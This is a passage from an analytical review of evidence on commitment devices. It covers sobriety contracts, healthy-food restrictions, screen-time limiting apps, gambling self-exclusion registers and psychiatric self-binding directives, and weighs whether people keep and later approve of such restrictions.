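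However, the drivers had little chance to find out, because the researchers acted on the choice about 90 rupees nine times out of ten to keep average pay similar across the groups. Drivers who turned down 150 rupees therefore seldom gave up that amount. They did not know these odds and had reason to take every question seriously, but steady demand is weak evidence that they would have kept choosing the contract if it had regularly cost them 150 rupees. The weekly totals also don't show whether the same men chose the contract each time.

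A comparison between groups is more informative. Schilbach randomly assigned some drivers to the sobriety contract throughout and others to a fixed payment of 90 rupees. On the last day, he gave everyone the same three choices.

| Fixed sum turned down | Drivers who had always had fixed pay | Estimated increase among drivers who had been on the sobriety contract |
|---|---|---|
| 90 rupees | 49% | 11 points |
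| 120 rupees | 37% | 13 points |
| 150 rupees | 31% | 14 points |

The last column combines drivers who had no choice about the contract with those who had chosen every week. Because the experience was assigned at random, the difference cannot come from keener people having signed up first. The estimates are imprecise, with margins of error about as large as the increases.

Some of the increase may come from drivers wanting to please the researchers. All the drivers met the researchers daily and took breath tests, so ordinary politeness should have affected both groups. But men who had been paid extra for sobriety had more reason to think the researchers approved of it. Schilbach can't rule this out, but he points out that the stakes were high and that drivers faced no disapproval when they arrived drunk, which they would have noticed over three weeks.

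Drivers who had come sober more often under the contract than before it were more willing to turn down the 150 rupees, so at least some of those who chose the contract again had seen it work. Drivers who had been drinking when they chose were less likely to want the contract, perhaps because alcohol had changed their preferences or because they doubted that they could stay sober.

The contract raised the share of drivers who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. But their overall drinking hardly fell, because many started later in the evening. Many had told the researchers they wanted to drink less, and they gave up money for a contract that did little to help them do so. They may still have valued sober days, and those offered the contract saved over 50 percent more at the office than those on fixed pay.

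### Trying out a healthier menu

Sadoff and Samek (2019), in *Can interventions affect commitment demand?*, tested whether experience with a device that removes options affects demand for it. In a food-delivery programme, some participants received information, others received similar information plus a trial of a restriction that let them order only healthy food, and a third group received neither. A month later, everyone could choose whether to have the restriction.

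Both the information and the combination doubled demand for the restriction, and the effect was larger and more robust among people who had tried it. The researchers found no evidence that the restriction made people less satisfied with their food. They conclude that many people don't realise how much a commitment device could help them.

This is better evidence than satisfaction among volunteers, because people experienced the restriction whether or not they wanted it. But information alone had a large effect, so the trial explains only part of the result. Some people may also have come to like healthier food, which would have made the restriction easier the second time. That would be a good reason to accept it, but they would then have wanted enforcement partly because they needed it less.

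People may also tend to keep whichever arrangement they have lived with, whether a restriction or the freedom to choose. In the earlier grocery experiment by Sadoff and colleagues, customers who had just swapped food were less likely to give up their next chance to do so.

### Why experience raised demand in some studies and not in others

More than half of the Philippine savers declined a second contract, whereas experience increased demand among the rickshaw drivers and the food-delivery customers. Part of the contrast arises because all the savers who were asked had accepted once, so demand among them could only fall. If some had accepted by accident, we would expect fewer to accept again even if nobody had learned anything.

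The first round of the same experiment is a fairer comparison. When the marketers first offered the instalment account, about 38 percent of people signed, before paying anything. At the second offer, 65 percent of finishers and 29 percent of defaulters agreed to a similarly non-binding order. Defaulters were somewhat less interested than the average person had been at the start, but there were only 63 of them, so the difference could be due to chance. Losing a day's wage does not seem to have put them off commitment altogether.

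The devices also differed in what people could learn from them. Customers restricted to healthy food can't fail, so they learn only what the restriction is like. The drivers could fail, but when they did they still received 60 rupees of the researchers' money. Savers who failed lost their own money, which is how those who had overestimated their self-control found out. In the gym experiment, some members learned this just by reading about their overoptimism, and they became less willing to sign.

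The savers also had little room to adjust, because they had agreed to a plan lasting several months. The data-entry workers could set a lower target, or none, the next time they had the option, and a failure cost them at most half a day's pay. Such small, frequent choices give people a chance to find a commitment that suits them before one bad result puts them off.

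## Usage logs of software that limits screen time

Software that limits screen time gives people small, frequent choices about whether to keep a commitment, and it records each one. These records can show a commitment weakening from one visit to the next, which a bank that hears from its clients every few months would miss. People who give up such a tool usually lose the restriction but face no penalty.

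*Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) studied the users of HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. Users list the sites, and on each visit the extension intervenes to discourage them from staying. Easy interventions show a timer. Medium ones hide the news feed until the user asks for it, or make the user set a time limit for the visit. Hard ones block scrolling until the user clicks a button, or close the tab when a countdown ends.

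The harder interventions saved more time. When the program chose an intervention at random for each visit to Facebook, the median visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention, 185 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one. Users had found the program themselves and received no pay, so they are unlikely to have installed it to please a researcher.

### How HabitLab users loosened their restrictions

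When they installed HabitLab, 8,372 users said how difficult they wanted the interventions to be. "Easy" was the most common answer and "no intervention" the least common. According to the paper's abstract, users typically begin with high-challenge interventions, but this overstates how strict they were. On later visits to the listed sites, they saw a prompt about what they wanted for that visit.

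Kovacs and colleagues followed the 1,240 users who answered this prompt at least 200 times. Most wanted some intervention at first, and many tried several levels. By the 200th answer, 73 percent chose no intervention, although they still had the program installed.

That figure covers only the 1,240 users who kept HabitLab installed and kept visiting the sites often enough to answer 200 times, so it is not a failure rate for everyone who installed the program. It leaves out people who uninstalled early and people who visited the sites too rarely, some of whom may have broken their habit.

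People who stopped using HabitLab may also have had good reasons to. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that some installed it to meet a deadline and cared less about distraction once the deadline had passed. Stopping then would reflect a change in circumstances rather than a lapse. Others may have found that the interventions eventually stopped working and became a distraction themselves.

### Users who asked to be asked again

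In another study, 644 users chose a difficulty and then saw a second prompt, where they could select when to choose again: on the next visit, or in an hour, a day or a week. The difficulty applied until then, so anyone who had lost interest in the goal could turn off the interventions and the prompts for a week with two clicks.

Forty-four percent of users most often chose to be prompted again on their next visit. The second most popular choice was a week, the longest option. The most common pair of answers was no intervention now and another prompt on the next visit. The preference for the next visit was stable over the first ten answers, so users don't seem to have tired of the prompts.

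Users seldom chose a harder option. Once they started always choosing no intervention, they only occasionally chose anything else. A guess that users would repeat their last answer was right 96 percent of the time if the program asked at most once an hour, and 93 percent if it asked at most once a week.

Kovacs and colleagues think users wanted to enjoy the site now without feeling they had given up on their goal. They compare these users to a dieter who promises to lapse only this once, then lapses repeatedly.

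The numbers from the gym example show what such a user would have to believe. Suppose a hard intervention causes her 8 units of annoyance now and brings 10 units of benefit later, and her β is 0.5. She values the benefits at only 5 on every visit, so she always refuses. If she thinks her β is 0.9, she expects to value them at 9 next time, so she expects to accept the intervention and is happy to be asked.

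If she thought her β was 0.7, she would expect to refuse again, so another prompt would be no use to her. She would want the program to impose the intervention from the next visit without asking. HabitLab did not offer that option, because users could have a hard intervention for the coming week only if they also accepted it for the current visit. The study therefore can't show how many would have bound themselves starting the next day. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that designers try this by asking people in advance which difficulty they will want.

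Some users may have valued the prompt as a reminder, but visits on which the program randomly showed a prompt were no shorter than visits without one. Keeping the option open also took little effort. The median user answered the difficulty prompt in 1.55 seconds, so a person with only a faint wish to cut down might still ask to see it again.

The logs are therefore consistent with both a goal that users still held and a hope they never acted on. The same person can have both if she wants to restrict every visit except the current one. Under the long-run criterion, that would be a reason to enforce her earlier choice. But a user who asks for another prompt is asking for another chance to decide, which is a weaker request than asking for enforcement.

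### What happened when the program asked less often

Kovacs and colleagues also tested whether the prompts themselves made people quit. In a 528-day study, they randomly assigned 1,108 users to see the difficulty prompt on all, half, a quarter or none of their visits. When no prompt appeared, the last chosen difficulty still applied. Nearly all of the users (1,029) quit during the study.

Users who saw the prompt on a quarter of visits quit at a rate 22 percent lower than those who saw it on every visit. The rate was 9 percent lower with prompts on half of visits and 7 percent lower with none, but either difference could easily be due to chance. Frequent prompts evidently annoyed people, and some complained about them when they uninstalled the program. Since never prompting was not clearly better than always prompting, Kovacs and colleagues think an occasional prompt helps by reminding users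 of the program and giving them a sense of control.

HabitLab kept users who saw no prompts at the difficulty they had chosen when they installed it, which is the closest the program came to enforcement. These users did not quit noticeably faster than people who could loosen their restrictions on every visit. Holding people to an earlier choice therefore need not make them quit sooner, at least when the choice is as mild as many of these were.

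### Phone limits that users could change only for the next day

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested a tool that made restrictions harder to loosen on impulse. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that did not mention smartphone use. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up about two and a half hours of the average participant's day.

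A random 60 percent of participants could set a daily limit for each app on their phone. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. When users reached a limit, Phone Dashboard blocked the app, but most could "snooze" the block by requesting a number of extra minutes, which began after a randomly assigned delay of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes. A fifth of the group could not snooze. To keep people from uninstalling Phone Dashboard, the researchers also let them switch off the limits permanently.

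Only about 4 percent did so. Of those who could set limits, 89 percent at some point set one that would have reduced their earlier use. In the last three weeks of the experiment, after the surveys had ended, 78 percent still had such a limit.

This is almost the reverse of what happened on HabitLab, where 73 percent of long-term users ended up with no intervention. The timing of the choice may be one reason. HabitLab asked people what they wanted as they arrived at a tempting site, whereas Phone Dashboard let them change only the next day's limit, and people with present bias would be expected to choose stricter limits for tomorrow than for today. But Allcott and colleagues also paid participants $25 for completing the study, and their limits stayed in place if users did nothing, while HabitLab users had to keep choosing.

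The surveys also asked participants how much they would ideally use each app and encouraged them to set their limits accordingly. Before the experiment, only 23 percent of participants had been moderately or very interested in limits, so many of those who set one probably would not have done so unprompted. Allcott and colleagues expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

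Screen time limits seem to reflect people's real wishes better than the gym contracts did. People tended to set stricter limits if they wanted to use their phones less, or if they had a higher behaviour change premium, the extra value they put on being pushed to change. In the gym experiment, that premium hardly predicted who would sign a contract.

### How snoozing weakened the limits

If participants had never snoozed their limits, the limits would have cut about 53 minutes a day from their earlier screen time. Access to the limits actually reduced use of the six main apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Allcott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to snoozing. People kept their limits in place but avoided more than half of the implied reduction.

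Participants spent some of the time they saved on other apps, which they were less likely to restrict. Use of those apps rose by 12 minutes a day. Participants also reported spending about four more minutes a day on the six main apps on other devices, although this estimate is imprecise. The net reduction in screen time was therefore perhaps 6 to 10 minutes a day.

A snooze may be a lapse, or it may be a response to a friend's urgent message. A delay could help separate the two. If the extra minutes start only after 20 minutes, the enjoyment also lies in the future, so present bias (β) shrinks its weight along with that of the later harm from the lost time. If the pull of the present lasts less than 20 minutes, someone who still asks for the minutes is judging more as they did when they set the limit. But a friend in trouble may not be able to wait that long. Allcott and colleagues left the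 comparison of the delays to a separate paper.

After three weeks with the limits, participants said they would give up an average of $4.20 to keep access for another three. About 58 percent would give up something, and 20 percent would give up more than $10. They had experienced the limits and had time to find ways around them, so their answers are better evidence than agreeing to limits before trying them. But most of them were valuing limits that they could snooze, so their answers show demand for some restraint, not necessarily for strict enforcement.

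The limits reduced use of the six apps by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 19 in the final week. In Allcott and colleagues' model, this effect should have grown, because social media use is habit-forming. In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people to cut back for three weeks. In the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended, these people still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than others. A weaker habit should have made the limits easier to keep, so the researchers suggest that motivation to use the limits may have declined.

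Just after the researchers reminded them of their recent use, participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. HabitLab users' repeated hope of doing better next time would suggest a much larger error. However, an average over three weeks is probably easier to predict than one's answer to a prompt when Facebook is about to open.

### When people left a restricted version of YouTube

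A time limit counts every minute on an app equally, but many people care more about how they spend those minutes. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) surveyed 606 American YouTube users about what they wanted to change. Of the goals they mentioned, 37 percent were about spending less time, and 51 percent were about watching more of one kind of video or less of another. For example, a person who wants to learn how to change a flat tyre may be happy to spend ten minutes on YouTube but not want to see comedy clips while doing so.

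The researchers built three versions of an app for watching YouTube videos. The Focus version opened with a search box, hid recommendations unless the user turned them on, and did not autoplay more videos. The Explore version opened with an endless list of recommendations, autoplayed related videos, and added the word "viral" to every search to bring up more tempting results. The Switch version let people move freely between the two.

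Forty-six people who wanted to change their YouTube use tried each version for a week, always using the Switch version last. They changed modes a median of 8.5 times in that final week. They often made the first few changes just to compare the modes. Later, some people left Focus mode to look for something new, and one discovered that a favourite singer had released a song. Others chose a mode to suit the visit, using Focus for learning and Explore for entertainment.

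Many also left Focus mode partway through a visit. They searched for a video, watched it and then switched to Explore to see related ones. This may not be a lapse, since they had already done what they came to do. One participant, looking for videos about Monopoly sets with family late at night, switched because searching took too much effort. A strict tool would also have prevented that switch, even though it seems harmless.

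| Typical result | Switch | Focus | Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Support for personal goals, from 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Sense of control, from 1 to 7 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Minutes of use in the week | 107 | 145 | 117 |

Participants rated both Switch and Focus significantly higher than Explore on all three scales. The only statistically significant difference between Switch and Focus was in satisfaction. The freedom to leave Focus mode did not appear to undermine people's goals, but the evidence that it helped is weak. The Switch version came last, after people had had two weeks to get used to the app, and the payment also rose each week.

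The temptation was also milder than on YouTube itself, because SwitchTube could not personalise its recommendations. People who wanted personalised recommendations could still open the ordinary YouTube app, and Lukoff and colleagues did not measure whether they did. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often people would abandon a restricted mode if their usual recommendations were one tap away.

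Still, the four kinds of switching show why a fixed block can frustrate people who remain committed to their goal. A tool might work better if it could distinguish a tutorial from a distraction. Some newer tools use AI to compare what is on the screen with the user's stated intention, as in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025).

### Limits people ignore and tools they uninstall

Lukoff and colleagues illustrate the designer's dilemma with two products. Apple's Screen Time is easy to ignore because people can dismiss a limit by tapping a button. Freedom, a computer program that blocks websites with no override, is more effective but may frustrate people so much that they stop using it.

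The frustration seems common. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a review in which strict lockouts outperformed notifications but users often complained about rigid restrictions. In a survey reported in *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), about 70 percent of respondents felt that they overused their phones, but only 20 percent had ever tried an app that limits use. Those who had tried one and quit called such apps annoying and impractical. An earlier HabitLab study by Kovacs and colleagues found that rotating the interventions made them more effective but led more people to quit.

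In the HabitLab data, a hard intervention shortened the median Facebook visit by 64 seconds compared with no intervention, and an easy one shortened it by 14. If people quit at a constant rate, the total time an intervention saves before they quit is proportional to its saving per visit divided by that rate. As a rough estimate, the hard intervention would therefore save less time overall than the easy one only if it made people quit more than 64 ÷ 14, or about 4.6, times as fast.

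That effect would be far larger than the differences that Kovacs and colleagues found between prompting schedules. But the calculation holds only if people who keep the tool also keep the hard setting, and most long-term HabitLab users did not. It also leaves out how unpleasant the restriction is, and a person may reasonably decide that saving a minute isn't worth constant irritation.

Phone Dashboard provides a more direct test because the researchers randomly assigned who could snooze their limits. According to the online appendix to *Digital Addiction*, 93 percent of the people who could not snooze completed the final survey, compared with 94 or 95 percent in the groups that could. The difference could easily be due to chance. Strictness did not drive people out of the study, but they would have lost a payment by leaving. People who found their limits too strict could also raise them for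 the next day or turn them off permanently.

Recent trials have mostly compared features other than how easily people can get past a given limit. Mertens and colleagues (2026) tested full-screen reminders that people could dismiss, comparing 35 iPhone users who received them with 35 who did not. Grüning and Popova (2025), in *Mindless Entry or Timeless Engagement?*, registered an experiment that compares a delay before an app opens with a delay after a set time in the app.

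A weak obstacle may be enough if people open an app out of habit. *Before You Scroll Again* describes a six-week field experiment with 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait briefly before another app opens and lets them turn back. They opened the delayed apps 57 percent less often. Users could still continue after the wait, which makes the tool easier to tolerate, but it may do little against a temptation that lasts longer than the wait.

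Logs can also make a weak tool look worse or better than it is. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of gradual interruptions to short-video feeds, found that 13.7 percent of consecutive sessions resumed within five minutes. Some people may have stopped only to answer a message, and others may have come back to earn more money from the study. Users' own impressions are unreliable too. *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which setting a time limit made no difference to the time people spent on an enjoyable task, or even increased it. In one experiment, 51 percent of people thought the limits had reduced their time on the task.

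ScienceAlert reports a 2026 trial by Sachdeva and colleagues in which people were more likely to stick to screen-time limits they had chosen themselves. Peña-Albert and colleagues (2026) suggest that tools should respond to what users do in the app as well as what they say they want. That could reduce frustration, but a tool based only on behaviour would have turned itself off for most long-term HabitLab users. If those users were lapsing, the tool would have shut off because of the impulses they had installed it to resist.

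A better compromise is to let people loosen any limit from the next day, or after a short delay if they need something sooner. This makes people wait when they are only tempted, but lets them drop a goal they no longer share without uninstalling the tool. Phone Dashboard worked much like this for most of its users, and few of them turned the limits off. In a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott and colleagues likewise recommend helping people to follow their long-run preferences while keeping as much flexibility as possible. The main uncertainty is whether unpaid users would keep such limits beyond the experiment's 12 weeks, especially now that short-video feeds are much more popular than in 2020.

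## Gambling self-exclusion and psychiatric self-binding directives

Most Phone Dashboard users could get past a limit within minutes, whereas betting companies must turn away anyone on a national self-exclusion register until the exclusion ends. Some psychiatric patients go further and ask doctors to treat them in a future episode of illness even if they refuse at the time. Other people enforce both kinds of commitment, so the evidence shows how people feel about a commitment they cannot easily leave.

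### How a self-exclusion register works

Australia's register, BetStop, opened in August 2023. A person enrols once, proves their identity and chooses a term from three months to life. About 180 licensed online and phone betting companies must then close the person's accounts, refuse any new account or bet, and stop sending marketing emails and texts. The companies identify enrolled people by checking customers' details against the register. Users can also nominate a support person, who is told when the exclusion is about to end. Eccles (2025) found in the *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* that users who cancelled early were less likely to have nominated a support person.

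According to The Daily Aus' *Online gambling sites found to have breached BetStop rules*, people who chose a lifetime exclusion through BetStop can cancel it only after three months have passed and they have talked to a counsellor or health professional.

Britain's online scheme, Gamstop, is stricter. It offers terms of six months, one year or five years and does not remove anyone before the term is up. Even then, people who want to gamble again have to ask for removal, as Clifford, Theobald and Arora (2021) describe in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the national online self-exclusion scheme*. Every online gambling company with a British licence has had to take part since April 2020.

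Self-exclusion is harder to enforce in casinos because many customers walk in without logging in to anything. The Missouri Gaming Commission's *About the List of Disassociated Persons* describes one of the strictest schemes. People who join the list agree to stay out of the state's riverboat casinos for life. After five years they may petition once for removal, but anyone who is removed and then rejoins stays on the list permanently. Casinos must remove listed people from their marketing lists, refuse them credit and cancel their loyalty points.

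### People who tried to leave early

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which oversees the national self-exclusion register BetStop, commissioned a survey of BetStop users and 30 interviews. *National Self-exclusion Register research* (ACMA, 2025) reports that 14 percent of users had tried to cancel their exclusion early, but only 2 percent had cancelled. Among people who had chosen a term of less than a year, 23 percent had tried and 16 percent had cancelled. Among those who had chosen a lifetime exclusion, 9 percent had tried and nobody had cancelled. People who chose shorter terms may have been less sure from the start, so the difference doesn't show that longer terms make people more content.

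A few interviewees had tried to cancel but gave up because they would have had to discuss their gambling with a doctor or counsellor. All of them later felt positive about having stayed on the register. Another user said that they would already have left if leaving had been easy, and that it was good that it was hard. That person wants both to leave and to be stopped from leaving, much like the gym member who would accept a cancellation on the morning of a visit but would have begged the gym a week earlier not to offer one.

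These interviews are encouraging, but they provide no evidence about people who succeeded in cancelling, and anyone who resented the register may have been less willing to talk about it. Gamstop's annual review for 2024 includes the story of a woman called Deb, who tried to get round her five-year exclusion and failed. When it ended, she immediately renewed it for another five years, and she has since made a film explaining why the scheme refuses early removal. Her story shows that people can come to approve of being held to their choice, but it can't show how often they do, because Gamstop chose to publish it.

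### How far to trust the satisfaction figures

Surveys of register users report high approval, and all of them have very low response rates.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford and colleagues, Britain | about 1,700 of 51,833 | 3% | 80% said the scheme delivered what they wanted |
| Ipsos for Gamstop, Britain | 4,651 of 175,000 | 3% | 78% said the scheme delivered what they wanted |
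| ACMA, Australia | 381 of 12,876 | 3% | 81% found the register helpful |

In the Australian survey, 3.5 percent of current users replied, compared with 1.3 percent of former users. Respondents also seem to have been unusually committed. Fifty-three percent had chosen a lifetime exclusion, compared with 39 percent of everyone on the register, and 24 percent had nominated a support person, compared with about one in ten active users, according to Eccles. Since people with lifetime exclusions were the least likely to try to cancel, the true share who had tried is probably above 14 percent.

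As a rough illustration, suppose people who found the register helpful were three times as likely to reply as everyone else. In every 100 replies, the 19 from people who did not find it helpful would then have to be multiplied by three, giving 57. The true approval rate would be 81 out of 138, or 59 percent, rather than 81 percent.

Satisfaction also depends on whether the exclusion worked. In the Ipsos survey, 85 percent of users who no longer gambled were satisfied, compared with 73 percent of all users, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK Gamstop self-exclusion scheme*. Ipsos concluded that the scheme helps people who want a lasting lifestyle change more than those who want a break, according to Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*.

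Interviewing the same people again avoids some of these problems. SBC News (2023) describes a study of British multi-operator schemes that reached 71 percent of its original participants nearly three years later, but that meant only 30 interviews.

Some people also join a register for reasons other than protection from temptation. In the Australian survey, 13 percent of respondents had not bet online or by phone in the year before they joined. Many of this group wanted to stop betting companies from contacting them, and 79 percent of the group chose a lifetime exclusion, though they had no current online or phone betting to give up. One interviewee joined to help get a home loan. The number of lifetime exclusions therefore overstates how many people want to be kept from gambling for good.

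### What people do when the exclusion ends

No published figure shows what share of Gamstop users renew, but the scheme's totals allow a rough estimate of how many stay on. By the end of 2024, 532,484 people had registered and 466,726 were still on the list, so about 66,000 had left. About 433,000 of the registrations dated from before 2024. If 71 percent of those people chose five years, as in the survey by Clifford and colleagues, then about 126,000 chose a year or less, and their terms had run out by the end of 2024. Even if everyone who left came from this group, 60,000 of them, or nearly half, were still on the list. (If fewer people chose five years, the number who stayed on would be larger.)

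Some of these people must have renewed, and others may never have asked for removal. As with the Philippine savers who rolled over accounts holding 100 pesos, doing nothing is weak evidence of commitment. But it is somewhat stronger evidence here, because someone who badly wanted to bet on a licensed site would have had a strong reason to ask for removal.

BetStop users can bet again as soon as their term is over. By June 2026, 65,430 people had registered and 25,270 were no longer excluded, but ACMA's *BetStop* statistics do not separate those who completed their term from those who cancelled. One former user told ACMA's researchers that they had not been thinking about gambling until a reminder email prompted them to start again. They waited for the exclusion to end and returned to the betting sites that same day. An email about the coming expiry prompted a few other users to talk with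 their support person about whether to register again.

Account records give a more hopeful picture, and they aren't skewed by people declining to answer a survey. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* compared people who excluded themselves for the first time with similar players who did not. The self-excluders spent an average of €399 in the four weeks before their exclusion and €32 in a four-week period a year after it ended. Their playing time fell from 33 hours to 6. Part of the drop is expected because people tend to exclude themselves after an unusually bad spell, and some may have moved to other sites. Still, most of them can't have been waiting impatiently for the exclusion to end.

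### How long people want to be bound

When Clifford and colleagues asked Gamstop users what they would change, over 40 percent wanted longer exclusions and 12 percent wanted shorter ones. Some found it stressful that they would be able to gamble again after only five years. Nearly all respondents were under an exclusion at the time (1,576 out of 1,703, according to Focus Gaming News' *10% of Gamstop users turn to unlicensed operators during self-exclusion*), so they knew what enforcement was like, but the results include few people who had left the scheme.

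In December 2024, Gamstop added a five-year exclusion that renews automatically. Gamstop reports that a year later, more than half of the people choosing a five-year exclusion picked this version. They chose renewal before experiencing the first five years, so it will be years before anyone knows how they feel about it.

Gamblers often sign up for self-exclusion just after a heavy loss rather than in a calm moment, which is another reason for caution about very long terms. One Australian user had known about BetStop for six months before joining on the spot, angry at having lost a lot of money. Gamstop reported that registrations in Britain tended to fall during England's matches at the 2026 World Cup and rise afterwards. A gambler interviewed for *‘We are not the ones to blame’*, a study of self-exclusion in Germany, said that he was always very radical when he wanted to stop and might well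 have asked for a lifetime ban.

Some of the German interviewees wanted an unlimited ban because a year would not be enough to recover, but they also wanted to be able to reverse it eventually. They thought a ban with no way out would put people off. Missouri's early experience supports this. When its casino ban was still irreversible, the office that ran it received 20 to 40 calls a week from people who wanted a ban but not for life, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Voluntary exclusions from casinos up sharply*. BetStop's three-month rule for lifetime exclusions seems a sensible answer, since that is long enough for the anger after a loss or a passing urge to bet to fade.

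### Complaints that enforcement is too weak

People who exclude themselves also complain that the ban fails. Evans (2026) reports in *BetStop failures put Palmerbet’s self exclusion controls under scrutiny* that the Australian betting company Palmerbet supplied inaccurate personal details for one self-excluded customer, who could keep using its services for another 18 months. Eccles found several serious breaches by betting companies. The ban can also fail when the details people gave the register do not match those on their betting account. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would also slow enrolment, and many people enrol in a crisis.

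People who exclude themselves particularly resent gambling marketing. A quarter of the Australian respondents said BetStop was at best somewhat effective at blocking marketing emails. The registers do not cover unlicensed sites, some of which advertise themselves as "not on GAMSTOP". One woman told researchers for Britain's Gambling Commission that such a message made her very angry because it felt as if someone had reached into her new life. In the two British surveys, 8 to 10 percent of users said they had gambled on unlicensed sites.

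Little of this appears in official complaints. Only 3 percent of the Australian respondents had ever complained to the register, though only about a third knew they could complain about marketing. One user tried to report a problem but gave up because they couldn't work out how to upload screenshots. Among the few complaints, some users objected that they had managed to open a new betting account while excluded, and others that they could not reopen their old accounts after the exclusion ended.

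### Whether the ban works without much enforcement

The longest follow-up is from Missouri. *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010) surveyed 113 people four to ten years after they joined the state's casino self-exclusion list. Most described the experience as positive and said they gambled less and had fewer gambling problems. But half of those who had tried to re-enter a Missouri casino had succeeded. The paper concludes that people benefited more from enrolling than from enforcement.

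That may be right, but the figure does not show it, because it covers only people who tried to get in, and much of a ban's effect comes from deterring people from trying. Casinos could have anyone on the list arrested for trespassing, and that threat may have kept people away even though guards often missed those who came. In one multi-venue scheme described in the review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, about a third of participants gambled at a venue they had excluded themselves from, but the main reason for complying was fear of the embarrassment of being caught. Such a threat deters people only while they believe in it. In the NCRG conference report *Discussing the Benefits and Challenges of Gambling Self-Exclusion Programs* (2008), a researcher called for stricter measures if enforcement was a priority, because many participants had entered casinos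 without penalty.

The Missouri sample is also small, and people who were still gambling heavily may have been harder to find or less willing to take part. Participants who also had treatment or joined a self-help group did better than the others, so the ban probably wasn't the only cause of the improvement.

### Asking in advance for psychiatric treatment

In a self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, a person writes an instruction while well for clinicians to treat them during a future severe episode of mental illness, even if they refuse at the time. Clinicians must then judge whether the illness has impaired the person's capacity to decide about treatment. If it has, they can treat the person involuntarily. Some jurisdictions in Europe, North America and Australasia have begun to provide for such directives in law.

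Enforcing a self-binding directive is much more drastic than enforcing a gambling ban. A betting company only has to refuse a customer, whereas clinicians have to impose treatment on someone who is objecting. They also have to judge that person's state of mind, while a gambling register needs only a matching name and a date. People write directives because they have suffered from getting treatment too late, but early in an episode they may still be able to decide for themselves. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, call this possibility the main concern about such directives.

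In late 2017, researchers sent a survey to the 20,134 people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK, and 1,131 people (5.6 percent), including carers, completed it. Of the 932 eligible respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77 percent) thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 (13 percent) were neutral and 90 (10 percent) were against it.

Gergel and colleagues analysed the reasons that 565 of these people gave. Of the 565, 82 percent were in favour, which is higher than the 77 percent among all respondents mainly because people with neutral views were much less likely to give reasons. The 77 percent figure is therefore the better guide to respondents' opinions.

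The question's wording may have raised support. Respondents were first told that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. The question then described this as a statement that the person wants their advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". It did not mention force or detention. People can use a care plan to refuse treatments as well as request them, so someone could have said yes because they wanted doctors to respect a refusal. The written reasons suggest that many respondents did have involuntary treatment in mind, but the headline figure doesn't show how many.

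### Reasons for and against

Of the 463 supporters who explained their view, 411 (89 percent) said that illness distorts their thinking. Several described becoming a different person. One said that they want to die only when depressed, and that it would be unfair if doctors accepted a refusal made in that state. Another already had such an arrangement, which lets staff detain them if necessary, and wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

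Many of these respondents say that during an episode they can't make the decision properly at all. That is a stronger reason to ignore a change of mind than the one for a savings account or a gym contract. A gym member weighs effort and health differently on the day, but she still understands the choice.

Twenty-six of the 65 opponents who gave reasons (40 percent) rejected that premise. One enjoyed mania, found it productive and did not want to go to hospital for it, but expected a psychiatrist to insist that the directive cover mania as well as depression. The same number objected that overruling people is wrong even if their thinking has changed. One said people have a right to make decisions "even if they are bad ones". The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and calls for an end to all involuntary treatment.

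About half of the opponents raised practical problems, as did nearly all of the people who were neutral and 14 percent of the supporters. A common worry was that a directive would go out of date, for example because the person who wrote it had changed their mind while well and not updated it. Even someone who distrusts their own judgement when ill would think it a mistake to enforce such a directive. Regular renewal would reduce this risk, as a fixed term does for gamblers. A few people also feared pressure from relatives or doctors when writing the directive.

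People who approve of the idea also often do not act on it. *Why have I not been told about this?*, which reports the wider results of the same survey, found that 88 percent of respondents wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64 percent had not done so.

### Whether people still approve after compulsion

Of the 565 respondents who gave reasons, 193 said that they had been detained involuntarily. Of those 193, 165 (85 percent) supported self-binding and 8 percent opposed it, compared with 80 percent and 13 percent of the other respondents. Experience of compulsion evidently had not turned most of those 193 people against the idea.

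However, they had mostly experienced detention that somebody else decided on, rather than having their own instructions carried out. People might accept treatment more readily because they had asked for it, or might feel betrayed if the directive fit the situation badly. Gergel and colleagues searched the literature in 2020 and found only three very small interview studies of patients' and clinicians' views on self-binding directives, along with legal and ethical analysis.

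They do cite some research on involuntary treatment in general, in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their treatment had been justified. Looking back on their last detention, one respondent to the bipolar survey agreed that doctors should follow the wishes they have when well, but said they had seen things very differently at the time. Researchers would need to ask patients both during an episode and afterwards to learn how strongly they objected and whether they later approved.

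People who never came to accept their detention may be missing from these results, because they have less reason to stay on a charity's mailing list or to answer a survey about planning their care. In *Why have I not been told about this?*, interest in self-binding was associated with past compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services, so a survey that reached fewer people who distrust those services would overstate support.

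## Welfare estimates: whether enforcement left people better off

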